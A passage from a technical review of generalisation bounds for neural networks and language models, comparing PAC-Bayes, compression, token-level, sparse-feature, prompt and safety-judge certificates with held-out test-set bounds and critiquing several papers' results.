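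For cross-entropy, the method needs labels and so loses its main attraction. With the smoothing used here, the loss can change 10,000 times as fast as the probability when the probability is near zero, so a bound based on the difference between two networks' probabilities is useless. Bazinet and colleagues instead compare the two networks' losses on held-out labelled examples. The best certificates were 0.074 nats on MNIST, against a test loss of 0.015, and 0.69 on CIFAR-10, against 0.22. Uniform guessing has a loss of 2.3, so both are far from vacuous, but developers who have held-out labels could certify the target directly.

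### Amazon reviews

The text experiments use Amazon polarity, a set of product reviews labelled positive or negative. The targets were DistilBERT and GPT-2, two pretrained language models fine-tuned as classifiers. Bazinet and colleagues kept about 500,000 labelled reviews for training and treated the other 85%, nearly three million reviews, as unlabelled. This time they trained the surrogate to imitate the target on the unlabelled reviews. This makes the two agree more often, but it also makes the surrogate depend on the data used to measure their disagreement. The surrogate's description length therefore enters the bound twice, once for its own error and once for the disagreement.

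They measured performance with a Huber loss, which is quadratic in the difference between predicted probability and label when the difference is small and linear when it is large. This loss changes slowly enough for the unlabelled method to work.

| Target | Surrogate's test loss | Surrogate's certificate | Target's test loss | Target's certificate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.015 | 0.027 | 0.012 | 0.059 | 4.9 |
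| GPT-2 | 0.035 | 0.052 | 0.010 | 0.152 | 15 |

The paper calls both certificates non-vacuous because they are below 0.18, the largest possible value of this loss. But a classifier that always gives each answer a probability of one half has a loss of 0.08. By that stricter standard, only the DistilBERT certificate is non-vacuous. For the plain error rate, the paper reports certificates below 50%, the error rate of random guessing, for both targets.

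Both surrogates take about 2 KB, but the GPT-2 surrogate performs much worse than the model it imitates. Because the description length counts twice, the search for the lowest bound favours a short description over a close imitation. DistilBERT is half the size of GPT-2, which may be why 2 KB was enough to imitate it.

The disagreement term is also useful without a certificate for either network. Developers often quantise a model, storing its weights with fewer bits so that it runs faster. Bazinet and colleagues certified that 4-bit versions of both classifiers have an error rate within about two percentage points of the original's. The original and 4-bit versions are all far too large for a compression bound, so the result doesn't bound the error rate of any one of them, but it does limit how much the error rate can change when a developer replaces an original with its 4-bit version.

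### Are the partition bounds vacuous?

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, report non-vacuous generalisation bounds for 32 pretrained ImageNet networks, using only the training images and without modifying the networks. However, Bazinet and colleagues describe bounds from the same theorem as vacuous. If Than and Phan's claim held, it would be the most useful result in this section, because their method needs no compression, random weights or extra data.

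The method divides the space of images into K regions, for example by picking K random points and assigning each image to the nearest one. The bound is the training error plus a term that depends on how many training images fall into each region, the total number of training images and the confidence level. This term is smaller when the images are spread evenly over the regions, but another part of it grows with K. With K = 200 and 1.28 million images, the term was 36.7 percentage points, and a perfectly even spread would still have given about 25.

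For a ResNet50 with a training error of 8.9% and a test error of 19.1%, this gives a bound of 45.6%. Across the 32 networks, the bound is mostly two to three times the test error, but well below the 99.9% error of random guessing among 1,000 classes. A search over K and another parameter lowers the added term to 33.0 points, but the search needs a correction for choosing the best value, which would probably add back several points.

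Dataset size explains part of the disagreement. The added term depends heavily on the number of examples, and Bazinet and colleagues applied the formula to MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose training sets are more than 20 times smaller than ImageNet's. Their error bounds were 86.55% for MNIST and 90.58% for CIFAR-10, while random guessing gives an error of 90%. Than and Phan's bounds were also loose on a small dataset, at 78% to 81% for three classifiers trained on 100,000 news items, whose test errors were 2.3% to 2.6%.

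The other stated objection is that the theorem requires regions independent of the training set, whereas the original experiments, according to Bazinet and colleagues, built them by clustering the training images. On the two small datasets, random regions were the only valid choice without extra data, and they made the bounds vacuous. The figures of 86.55% and 90.58% come from regions built on the separate unlabelled set. Than and Phan's revised paper meets this objection by drawing the centres of the regions at random, and its ImageNet figures remain well below 99.9%.

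Both versions have a more serious problem. The added term is 36.7 points for all 32 networks, which range from 8 million to 645 million weights. Than and Phan acknowledge that this term mostly does not depend on the model, and they state that the bound applies whether or not the model was trained on the same data. A lookup table contradicts the second claim. Suppose a program stores all 1.28 million training images with their labels, returns the stored label for any of those images and answers "goldfish" for every other image. Its training error is zero and its population error is about 99.9%. The theorem would certify an error of at most 36.7%, which would be wrong for practically every training set, although the theorem allows the bound to fail for only 5% of them.

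The proof is wrong because it takes the model as known and then treats the training images in each region as a fresh random sample. That step is valid only for a model chosen before the sample was drawn. A trained model depends on those images, which is also why Hoeffding's inequality fails on training data. For a model that is independent of the data, the partition is unnecessary, because Hoeffding's inequality adds only about a tenth of a percentage point at this sample size. The ImageNet figures may well lie above the true error rates of all 32 networks, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

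### The results side by side

The table gives one or two results for each method. "Random" means that the certificate covers a network with random weights. For the three rows from Lotfi and colleagues, the error is the training error implied by the certificate and the file size.

| Method and source | Data | What the bound covers | Bound | Error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised distribution, Dziugaite and Roy | MNIST, two classes | Random, 600 units | 16.1% | 3.4% | 4.7 |
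| Optimised distribution, Dziugaite and Roy | MNIST, two classes | Random, two layers of 1,200 units | 22.3% | 3.5% | 6.4 |
| Standard pruning, Lotfi and colleagues | MNIST | Compressed network | 47.9% | about 1% | about 50 |
| Subspace and rounding, Lotfi and colleagues | MNIST | Compressed network | 11.6% | about 4% | about 3 |
| Subspace and rounding, Lotfi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Compressed network | 58.2% | about 33% | about 1.8 |
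| Learned prior, listed by Picard-Weibel and colleagues | MNIST | Random | 1.55% | 1.04% | 1.5 |
| Learned prior, Bazinet and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Random | 14.0% | 11.3% | 1.2 |
| Surrogate from a random subset, Bazinet and colleagues | MNIST | Unmodified network | 1.79% | 0.50% | 3.6 |
| Surrogate from a random subset, Bazinet and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Unmodified network | 17.4% | 5.84% | 3.0 |
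| Imitating surrogate, Bazinet and colleagues | Amazon reviews (Huber loss) | Unmodified DistilBERT | 0.059 | 0.012 | 4.9 |
| Partition, Than and Phan | ImageNet | Unmodified ResNet50 (not a valid certificate) | 45.6% | 19.1% | 2.4 |

Methods that use part of the labelled data to build the prior have the lowest ratios of bound to test error, and the ratios are lowest when the certified network is mediocre. On CIFAR-10, the network with a ratio of 1.2 has a bound of 14.0% and a test error of 11.3%. A ResNet18 trained in the ordinary way has a higher bound, 17.4%, but about half the test error, so a developer who chose the network with the lower bound would get the less accurate one.

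## How close bounds come for language models

The text classifiers in the previous section label whole reviews, so each review is one independent example and the error rate cannot exceed 100%. During pretraining, a language model predicts each token of a long text from the tokens before it. Tokens in the same text are not independent, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, has no upper limit. Early bounds for language models handled both problems in ways that made the bounds much looser, and later ones are tighter.

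### Scoring next-token predictions

Bounds for language models cap the cross-entropy loss with the smoothing described earlier, which mixes in a share α of uniform guessing over the V tokens in the vocabulary. Smoothing raises the loss by at most −log₂(1 − α) bits per token and limits it to log₂(V/α). With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, an α of 1% raises the loss by at most about 0.015 bits and gives a maximum of 22.3 bits. An α of 50% raises it by up to one bit and gives a maximum of 16.6. Because the complexity term multiplies this maximum, heavy smoothing tends to give a tighter bound when the complexity term is large.

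Uniform guessing over a vocabulary of V tokens has a loss of log₂ V bits per token, which is 15.6 for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and 18.0 for the vocabulary of about 256,000 in Google's Gemma models. This is only a few times a good model's loss, so a bound can have a low ratio to the test loss and still guarantee little. It is therefore useful to also calculate how much of the model's improvement over uniform guessing the bound guarantees. For example, if uniform guessing has a loss of 16 bits, the model's loss is 4 and the bound is 10, the ratio is 2.5 and the bound guarantees half the improvement.

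### From documents to tokens

Lotfi and colleagues avoided the dependence between tokens by counting each document as one example, scored by its average loss per token. This leaves few examples, and Finzi and colleagues point out that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. If a model has one 4-bit weight for every 20 training tokens and its training documents are 2,000 tokens long, it has 400 bits of weights per document. The bound's square-root complexity term is then nearly 12 times the maximum loss.

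A useful bound therefore needed extreme compression. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps a model's starting weights fixed and trains a correction to each weight matrix, which is the product of two thin matrices. Lotfi and colleagues' method, SubLoRA, combines LoRA with the random subspace from their 2022 work on images. The table gives losses in bits per token, for which uniform guessing gives 15.62.

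| Model | Bound | Held-out loss | Ratio | Share of improvement guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 | 1.15 | 69% |
| LoRA only | 13.09 | 11.21 | 1.17 | 57% |
| Random subspace only | 14.59 | 13.85 | 1.05 | 58% |
| Uncompressed | 70.76 | 4.35 | 16.3 | none |

SubLoRA's bound is only 15% above its held-out loss, the lowest ratio in the table, but the model is very poor and has the highest loss there. Its loss of 10.53 bits is equivalent to guessing among about 1,500 equally likely tokens, compared with about 20 for the uncompressed model's 4.35 bits.

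In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), Lotfi and five co-authors counted tokens instead of documents as data points. For each position in the training text, they compared the model's loss on the actual token with its expected loss if the next token were drawn again after the same context. Given the context, this difference is zero on average, even though neighbouring tokens are related. Azuma's inequality limits the sum of these differences much as Hoeffding's inequality limits a sum of independent ones. In the example above, counting tokens raises the number of data points 2,000-fold, so the square-root term falls from nearly 12 times the maximum loss to about a quarter of the maximum loss.

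The resulting guarantee is narrower because it bounds the expected loss on a redrawn next token, averaged over the contexts in the training set, and does not cover new documents. A model that predicted as well as possible after every training context and guessed uniformly everywhere else would have an excellent token-level population loss but be useless. A highly compressed model is unlikely to behave this way, since doing so would require a very long description, but the theorem does not rule it out. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the link between generalising to redrawn tokens and generalising to new documents is not fully understood. A token-level bound is also hard to check because a corpus usually contains only one continuation of any long context, so the loss on new documents is a stand-in for the quantity that the theorem bounds.

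### Compute-optimal models

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues estimated how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more training text. Under their "Chinchilla" scaling laws, the best ratio is the same at every scale, about one parameter per 20 tokens according to Finzi and colleagues. A compute-optimal model stored at 4 bits per weight therefore takes up 0.2 bits per training token, whatever its size.

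Finzi and colleagues improved on Azuma's inequality, which assumes that the loss could swing across its whole range at every token. Their version measures how far each loss was from the loss that the model itself expected, given its predicted probabilities. Let K be the description length per token in nats, plus a negligible confidence term. With high probability,

population loss ≤ training loss + K ln V + √(2K) + Σ√K + quantisation gap

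Here the population loss is the token-level loss of a smoothed and quantised version of the model, and the training loss is that of the original. The quantisation gap is the rise in training loss from storing weights in fewer bits, and Σ measures how much the losses vary. K ln V and √(2K) come from the maximum loss and from smoothing. Finzi and colleagues choose α, the share of the certified model's probability that is uniform guessing, to minimise their combined contribution, which gives about K/(1 + K). At 4 bits per weight, K is 0.139 and α is about 12%.

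The paper's worked example has a vocabulary of 50,000, 3 bits per weight and a training loss of 2 nats, or 2.9 bits. The maximum-loss term adds 1.8 bits, smoothing 0.7, quantisation 0.1 and loss variation 0.05, which brings the bound to about 5.5 bits. The bound is therefore 1.9 times the training loss, and it guarantees 79% of the improvement over uniform guessing that the model achieves on its training text. I compare with training loss because the paper gives no held-out loss, but the two are usually very close for models that see their training text about once. At 4 bits per weight, Azuma's form of the bound would add about 5 bits even with the best smoothing, while the new form adds a little over 3.

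Finzi and colleagues claim in their paper's title that compute-optimal models "provably generalize better with scale". Their evidence comes from Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, whose training text and intermediate checkpoints are public. With 4 bits per weight, the bound fell as the models grew. But the two largest additions to the training loss, for maximum loss and smoothing, total 2.9 bits at every size. According to the paper's fitted curve, the loss-variation term falls from about 0.4 bits at 70 million parameters to about 0.17 at 7 billion. The quantisation gap also shrinks, but it starts at only a fraction of a nat. So the bound falls mainly because larger models have a lower training loss, and the certified generalisation gap improves only slightly. The paper leaves out the 12-billion-parameter model, which failed to quantise properly, and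 interpolates the figures for the two smallest models.

The paper also gives a second argument that the gap shrinks with scale. During a single pass through the text, a model's loss starts high and falls. The total loss during that pass, minus the final model's loss on the same text, estimates how much information moved from the text into the weights. On the Pythia models this estimate grew roughly as the square root of model size, so the information per token falls as models grow. At these sizes the estimate is still larger than the quantised file, but curves fitted to the two cross at around 20 to 30 billion parameters. The bound on the gap would then shrink by a factor of about 1.5 for every tenfold increase in training text.

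This second version is not a certificate. It subtracts the number of bits that the final model needs to encode the text, but, as Finzi and colleagues note, that number is not a strict lower limit. A better encoding might need fewer bits, and the result could then fall below the true information content.

### A sparse-feature certificate for Gemma-2B

Compressing a language model degrades it, so Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal tried to certify models without changing their weights. In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, they use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Their proxy is the original model with one layer's activations replaced by the autoencoder's reconstruction, which uses at most 64 features per token. The bound includes a penalty for the set of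 features the proxy may use, plus the measured difference in loss between the proxy and the original model.

For Gemma-2B, which has two billion parameters, the collected features were those active at least once in 6,250 sequences of 32 tokens. There were 15,985 of them, out of 16,384 in the dictionary. The losses were then measured on 70,000 other sequences.

| Part of the bound | Bits per token |
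|---|---|
| Proxy's loss | 6.39 |
| Measured difference between proxy and original | 0.50 |
| Allowance for features outside the set | 0.12 |
| Charge for choosing the set | 6.49 |
| Remaining confidence term | 0.10 |
| Certificate | 13.60 |

The certificate covers the original Gemma-2B with its weights unchanged, but only after smoothing with an α of 50%, so half of the certified model's probability comes from uniform guessing. The 6.39 bits is the proxy's smoothed loss, and the original's may differ by up to 0.5 bits. The bound is therefore between 2.0 and 2.3 times the loss of the model it covers, and it guarantees a little over a third of the improvement over guessing. Both smoothing and the short sequences raise the loss.

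The model and the autoencoder were fixed before the 70,000 sequences were drawn, so the sequences are a held-out set and the certificate does not depend on how Gemma was trained. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the frozen model would give a tighter bound. That bound would be about 0.1 bits above the measured loss, or between 6 and 7 bits in total. They defend their certificate as an explanation, because it links the guarantee to the sparsity of the model's representations.

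The explanation is weak because nearly half of the certificate comes from an unnecessary penalty for selecting features. Choosing 15,985 of 16,384 features is the same as choosing 399 to leave out, which takes about 1,870 nats. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal use a formula that gives about 16,400 nats, because it greatly overestimates the amount when the set is nearly the whole dictionary. With the exact count, the penalty would fall from 6.5 to 2.2 bits and the certificate to about 9.3 bits. But the features came from separate sequences, so the theorem does not require this penalty. Without it, the same method certifies about 7.2 bits.

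They also report that the larger model is easier to certify. When they used only 1,000 sequences to collect features, Gemma's bound rose to 15.4 bits and stayed below uniform guessing, while the bound for GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, rose to 20.1 and became vacuous. They conclude that larger models have more compressible representations. However, GPT-2's dictionary has 24,576 features, 50% more than Gemma's, so a small sample is more likely to miss some of them. This could also explain the result, and a comparison of two models with different dictionaries can't show which explanation is right.

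### Bounds for prompts

Developers often adapt a language model by changing only its prompt, which is short and so takes few bits to describe. In 2023 Akinwande and colleagues used a language model's probabilities as the prior over prompts, which gives natural-sounding prompts short codes. For prompts that classify images with the vision-language model CLIP, their bounds were often within a few percentage points of the test error, but these tasks had thousands of labelled examples.

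In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang apply the idea to a few hundred examples. They use Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify whether online comments are hate speech. They shorten the code by first giving the prior model some text, such as a sentence saying that a prompt for hate-speech classification follows. They then search automatically for the prompt with the lowest bound at 90% confidence.

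| Prompt | Text given to the prior | Code length (nats) | Training error | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | none | 39.6 | 20.0% | 14.5% | 198% |
| Written by hand | task description | 26.9 | 17.5% | 14.5% | 150% |
| Optimised for accuracy | task description | 83.3 | 8.7% | 14.1% | 163% |
| Optimised for the bound | none | 44.5 | 13.3% | 14.9% | 88% |
| Optimised for the bound | task description | 17.4 | 13.1% | 11.2% | 46.8% |
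| Optimised for the bound | optimised text | 28.9 | 13.3% | 10.4% | 69.5% |

The best bound, 46.8%, is 4.2 times the test error and just below the 50% error of a coin flip. It is for the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which takes about 25 bits to describe. The long prompt that the search found when optimising for accuracy had the lowest training error but takes many more bits to describe. The bounds are not strictly comparable, because the search tested better prompts on more examples, up to 160. The 95% confidence intervals of all the test errors overlap, so the experiment does not show that optimising for the bound gives better prompts.

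Part of the slack comes from the inequality used to compute the bound. The figures in the table match the refined Tolstikhin–Seldin formula from earlier in this report. But Madras and colleagues print the older formula, which would give a bound of 61% for the best prompt. The binary-KL form would give about 37% for the same prompt and data.

The guarantee also has two gaps. The number of examples depended on how well each prompt was doing, which needs a small correction. The "optimised text" in the last row came from prompts found in an earlier run on the same task, but the paper does not describe keeping that run's data out of the bound.

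### Fine-tuned safety judges

Researchers have also begun to bound what fine-tuning adds to a pretrained model, for example in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). The tightest results for language models so far concern safety judges, which read a prompt and a response and label them safe or unsafe. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) certifies judges built from five guard models, which are Llama Guard 3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3Guard with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion. Each example is one labelled item and the main loss is the error rate, so the bound needs neither a way to handle dependent tokens nor smoothing.

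The guard model's own weights cost nothing in the bound, because its developers fixed them before the fine-tuning data were drawn. Only the adaptor, the part that fine-tuning changes, needs a description. Lamb and colleagues compare several kinds:

- Standard LoRA adaptors take between 0.8 million and 28 million bits.
- LoRA-XS trains only a tiny matrix for each weight matrix, between fixed factors computed from the original weights. For the smallest Llama Guard it takes roughly 2,600 to 4,500 bits.
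- LoRA-T trains between one and four numbers, which in its "tied" version are shared by all the weight matrices in a layer.
- LoRA-GT, their own variant, is the tied version with one scaling factor for the whole adaptor instead of one per layer.

Quantisation stores each trained number as a small integer and needs a scaling factor to convert it back, which adds to the total size. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard, with one trained number per layer and 2 bits for each, the numbers take 64 bits and the 32 scales take 512. Sharing one scale across all layers cuts the total from 576 bits to 80, or ten bytes. A random seed and some bookkeeping add a little more.

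The four datasets have between 792 and 300,567 training examples. Lamb and colleagues use every example both to train the adaptor and to compute the certificate, which holds at 95% confidence. The table gives the range of error rates across the five models. For each model and dataset, the LoRA-GT figures come from the configuration with the tightest certificate, and the LoRA figures come from the one with the lowest test error.

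| Dataset | Training examples | LoRA test error | LoRA-GT test error | LoRA-GT certificate | Ratio for LoRA-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 8.7–11.2% | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% | 1.9–2.7 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6% | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% | 1.5–2.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8% | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% | 1.05–1.6 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% | 1.04–1.10 |

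Standard LoRA has a certificate of 100% in every case. Even on BeaverTails, its shortest description takes more than two bits per example. LoRA-GT lowers the BeaverTails certificates to between 16.9% and 22.6%, within two percentage points of the test error. The adaptor's description length affects the certificate far more than the size of the guard model does. On BeaverTails, the certificate is 17.4% for the smallest Qwen3Guard and 16.9% for the largest.

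The loss of accuracy is often substantial, although Lamb and colleagues describe it as generally slight. On BeaverTails, LoRA-GT's test error is 2.1 to 6.7 points higher than LoRA's, so the judge makes 15% to 46% more mistakes. On Egida it makes up to twice as many. The worst case is the smallest Llama Guard on Aegis, where the error rises from 11.8% to 28.2%. Most of the difference appears before quantisation, so it comes from training so few numbers. The Egida and OpenAI Moderation test sets have only 196 and 336 examples, so their test errors are uncertain by about five points either way. The results omit the guard models' errors without an adaptor, so they don't show how much the few trained bytes improve the judge.

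A second set of certificates covers the Brier loss, the squared difference between the judge's predicted probability and the true label (0 or 1). This loss matters when developers block a response only above some probability threshold. Lamb and colleagues call these certificates non-vacuous on all four datasets, but a judge that always answered 50% would have a Brier loss of 0.25. By that standard, all five certificates on Egida, which range from 0.307 to 0.337, are vacuous, as is one of the five on OpenAI Moderation. The certificates for the two larger datasets are between 0.129 and 0.224.

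#### Bound forms and compression

Lamb and colleagues used a version of Catoni's bound that holds for every value of its free parameter at once and gives exactly the same number as the binary-KL form. They compared it with four closed forms on their own adaptors. The square-root forms, including the one Lotfi and colleagues used, were looser by about 1.5 points on average, and the other two, including the quadratic form, were looser by about 6.9 points.

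This reverses the order in the running example, where the quadratic form was much tighter than the square-root form. The order changes because these judges make far more mistakes than the classifier in the running example, which had a training error of 2%. With a training error of 18% and a complexity of 0.1 nats per example, roughly the situation on Egida, the binary-KL form gives 38.6%, the square-root form 40.4% and the quadratic form 49.4%. The quadratic form works well for an accurate image classifier but can be a poor choice for a judge with noisy labels.

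The best amount of compression depends on dataset size. Storing each trained number in 2 bits gave the lowest average certificates on the two small datasets, while 4 bits was better on the two large ones. With 300,000 examples, a few hundred extra bits barely loosen the bound, so the accuracy lost to coarse rounding matters more.

#### What the judge certificates cover

Each certificate covers one source of prompts and responses. On BeaverTails the responses come from Alpaca-7B, an older open model, and on Egida they come from a mixture of ten open models. A developer who monitors a newer model, or changes the system prompt or sampling settings, has to recompute the certificate on labelled examples from the new source, which takes one pass over them if the adaptor is fixed. The guarantee fails if the guard model saw the certification examples during its own training. Lamb and colleagues say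 they are not aware of any such overlap.

The paper also compares its certificates with Chernoff test-set bounds computed on held-out data, which made up between 0.1% and 50% of the training examples. With very few held-out examples, the training-set certificate was lower, by up to 27 points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI Moderation. The test-set bound became tighter when the held-out share reached about 10% on Egida (about 80 examples) and OpenAI Moderation (about 130), and about 1% on Aegis (about 290). On BeaverTails the two bounds stayed within three points of each other. A test-set bound also applies to a standard LoRA adaptor, which had a lower test error than LoRA-GT for every model on every dataset.

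## Whether a bound adds anything to a held-out set

Every training-set certificate has the same rival as those for the safety judges: a test-set bound, which is much easier to compute.

### The exact binomial bound

Suppose a finished classifier has an unknown error rate p. If its developers test it on m independent held-out examples, the number of mistakes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in m tosses of a biased coin. The probability of k mistakes or fewer is

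Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(m, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(m − i)

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i examples from m. This probability falls as p rises. The binomial-tail bound is the largest p for which it is still at least δ. If the true error rate were higher than that, the developers would have had less than a δ chance of seeing so few mistakes.

Foong and colleagues take this bound from a 2005 tutorial by John Langford and note that, for a loss that only counts mistakes, it is tight among test-set bounds. With no mistakes, the sum is (1 − p)^m, so the bound is 1 − δ^(1/m), or roughly 3/m at 95% confidence. For a classifier that mislabels 2% of its held-out examples, the 95% bound on the error rate is 9.1% with 50 examples, 6.2% with 100, 2.9% with 1,000 and 2.2% with 10,000.

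Like the Hoeffding version, this bound does not depend on the model's size or type. However, the developers cannot train on the held-out examples. If they later retrain on all the data, the new network is probably better, but the bound applies only to the network trained without those examples.

### Thirty to sixty examples

Holding out data for testing hurts most when the dataset is small, so small datasets should favour PAC-Bayes bounds. Foong and colleagues tested this on artificial problems with 30 to 60 examples. Each input was a single number, and its label depended on whether a random smooth curve was above or below a threshold at that point.

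They wanted to know how tight each bound could be in principle, so for each one they trained a neural network that takes a small dataset and returns a classifier or, for PAC-Bayes, a prior and a posterior. They trained the network on 80,000 problems to minimise the average PAC-Bayes bound or the average held-out error, then measured the average bound on 1,024 new problems at 90% confidence. They varied the share of each dataset used to build the prior, or to train the classifier for the test-set bounds, from none to 80%.

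The best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly lower than any Chernoff test-set bound. The lowest bound was the binomial test-set bound that used 40% of the data for training and held out 60%.

A calculation with one of these splits helps to explain the result. With 30 examples, 18 are left to compute the bound. Suppose the classifier gets one of the 18 wrong, and the PAC-Bayes posterior equals its prior, so that the divergence is zero. At 90% confidence, the bounds are:

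- 19.9% for the exact binomial bound
- 24.4% for the Chernoff bound
- 34.7% for the PAC-Bayes bound in its binary-KL form

The last increase comes entirely from the ln(2√n) term, which nearly doubles the complexity term at 18 examples. Catoni's bound avoids that term if its parameter suits the problem, and then gives 24.4%. Foong and colleagues prove that the standard PAC-Bayes argument can't do better on average than the binary-KL formula with the ln(2√n) term removed. When the divergence is zero, that formula is the Chernoff bound. The PAC-Bayes and Chernoff arguments both apply Markov's inequality to an exponential, which makes their bounds looser than one computed from exact binomial probabilities. It is an open problem whether a PAC-Bayes bound could reduce to the binomial bound when the posterior equals the prior.

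The test-set method gave a slightly tighter guarantee but a worse classifier. With 40% of the data used for training or for the prior, its classifier's true error was about twice that of the PAC-Bayes classifier, which had learned from all the data. A developer with 30 examples might reasonably prefer the PAC-Bayes classifier despite its weaker guarantee, but few such developers would also have 80,000 similar problems on which to tune a prior.

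### Fourteen certificates and their test-set bounds

For real datasets, the most direct comparison is a table by Picard-Weibel and colleagues. They calculated a Chernoff test-set bound for each of 14 published PAC-Bayes certificates, at the same 96.5% confidence. The first six certificates come from *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2021) and the other eight from *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020). All 14 use learned priors of the kind described earlier.

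The certificates cover random networks drawn from the posterior, while the test-set bounds cover the single network at the centre of the prior. Picard-Weibel and colleagues list only the central network's test error. The table below adds the random networks' test error from the two original papers and divides each bound by the test error of the predictor it covers. All figures except the ratios and the number of examples are percentages.

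| Data and network | Examples for the bound | PAC-Bayes certificate | Error of random network | Ratio | Test-set bound | Error of prior's centre | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 1,840 | 14.0 | 8.2 | 1.71 | 9.41 | 7.7 | 1.22 |
| Bioresponse | 1,500 | 31.8 | 26.7 | 1.19 | 29.1 | 26.1 | 1.11 |
| Har | 4,119 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.67 | 3.07 | 2.4 | 1.28 |
| Electricity | 18,124 | 22.3 | 21.4 | 1.04 | 22.90 | 22.1 | 1.04 |
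| Mammography | 4,473 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.47 | 2.02 | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| MNIST, small fully connected | 30,000 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 1.31 | 2.74 | 2.5 | 1.10 |
| MNIST, larger fully connected | 30,000 | 2.79 | 2.02 | 1.38 | 2.24 | 2.02 | 1.11 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 30,000 | 1.55 | 1.04 | 1.49 | 1.20 | 1.04 | 1.15 |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, 50% for prior | 30,000 | 29.01 | 25.37 | 1.14 | 25.83 | 25.18 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, 70% | 18,000 | 23.77 | 21.61 | 1.10 | 22.49 | 21.69 | 1.04 |
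| CIFAR-10, 13 layers, 50% | 30,000 | 21.27 | 18.80 | 1.13 | 19.73 | 19.14 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10, 13 layers, 70% | 18,000 | 17.58 | 15.88 | 1.11 | 16.49 | 15.78 | 1.04 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 50% | 30,000 | 19.54 | 16.86 | 1.16 | 17.44 | 16.88 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 70% | 18,000 | 16.67 | 14.75 | 1.13 | 15.60 | 14.90 | 1.05 |

The test-set bound is lower in every row except Electricity. The PAC-Bayes ratios run from 1.04 to 1.71 and the test-set ratios from 1.03 to 1.35. (Dividing the certificates by the centre's error instead, as the original table invites, would change the range to 1.01 to 1.82.)

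The exception probably depends on a poorly trained prior. The Electricity prior had an error of 22.1%, which the posterior reduced to 21.4%. In a second run, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used a little of the prior's data to choose the best checkpoint from its training. The certificate hardly changed, at 22.1%, but the error at the prior's centre fell to 20.5%, which would give a Chernoff test-set bound of 21.3%. With the better prior, the test-set bound is therefore lower than the certificate here too.

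The test-set column calculates its bounds as if the errors were measured on the examples reserved for the certificate, but they come from each dataset's separate test set. This makes the test-set bound look too tight for the convolutional MNIST network, whose random version had an error of 1.27% on its training data and only 1.04% on the test set. A held-out set of 30,000 images with an error of 1.27% would give a bound of 1.44%, much closer to the certificate of 1.55%. The CIFAR-10 rows also use too many examples, because the original paper reserved 25,000 and 15,000 images, and one prior's error should be 15.87%, not 15.78%. Correcting these mistakes raises the affected bounds by less than 0.2 percentage points and does not reverse any result.

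### What the prior has to contain

Picard-Weibel and colleagues also explain why a good certificate needs such a well-trained prior. Most PAC-Bayes bounds depend on the posterior only through its average training loss and its divergence from the prior. The posterior that minimises such a bound adjusts each network's prior probability according to its training loss alone, because changing the relative probability of two networks with equal training loss would add divergence without reducing the loss.

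The best possible bound therefore depends only on how the prior spreads its probability over training losses. The architecture and the source of the data affect the bound only through that spread. If the spread were the same for correctly labelled photographs as for randomly labelled ones, the best bound would be the same for both. The bound can be low for the real labels only if the prior already gives more probability to networks that fit them than to networks that fit random labels.

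The average loss under a prior is a poor guide to the bound it leads to, because what matters is the probability that the prior gives to good classifiers. Picard-Weibel and colleagues give an example with 500 training examples and two classifiers, one perfect on the sample and one wrong half the time. A prior that gives each a probability of one half has an average loss of 25%, but the best posterior gets a bound of 6.2%. A prior that puts all its probability on a single classifier with a 10% loss has a lower average loss but a worse bound, 15.5%.

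They calculate how much probability is needed for one of Catoni's bounds. For a fixed parameter λ, its lowest value over all posteriors is

−λ ln(average under the prior of e^(−training loss/λ)) + 1/(8nλ) + λ ln(1/δ)

Suppose the prior gives probability w to networks with no training mistakes, and the other networks fit the training data too badly to contribute. The first term becomes λ ln(1/w), and with the best λ the whole expression equals √(ln(1/(wδ))/(2n)). This is the compression bound with ln(1/w) in place of c ln 2. A certificate of 1.5% on 60,000 examples at 96.5% confidence requires w to be at least about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, which corresponds to a 34-bit description.

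The theorem covers priors of any shape and gives a slightly weaker condition. It can certify 1.5% on MNIST only if the prior puts a probability above 5.3 × 10⁻¹² on networks with a training error below 1.65%.

That condition is hard to satisfy. A model that guesses every label at random has a chance below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ of doing so well. Picard-Weibel and colleagues also consider a prior that already divides the digits perfectly into 20 equal clusters, two per digit, and guesses only each cluster's label. Its chance of getting all 20 labels right is 10⁻²⁰, which is still far too low.

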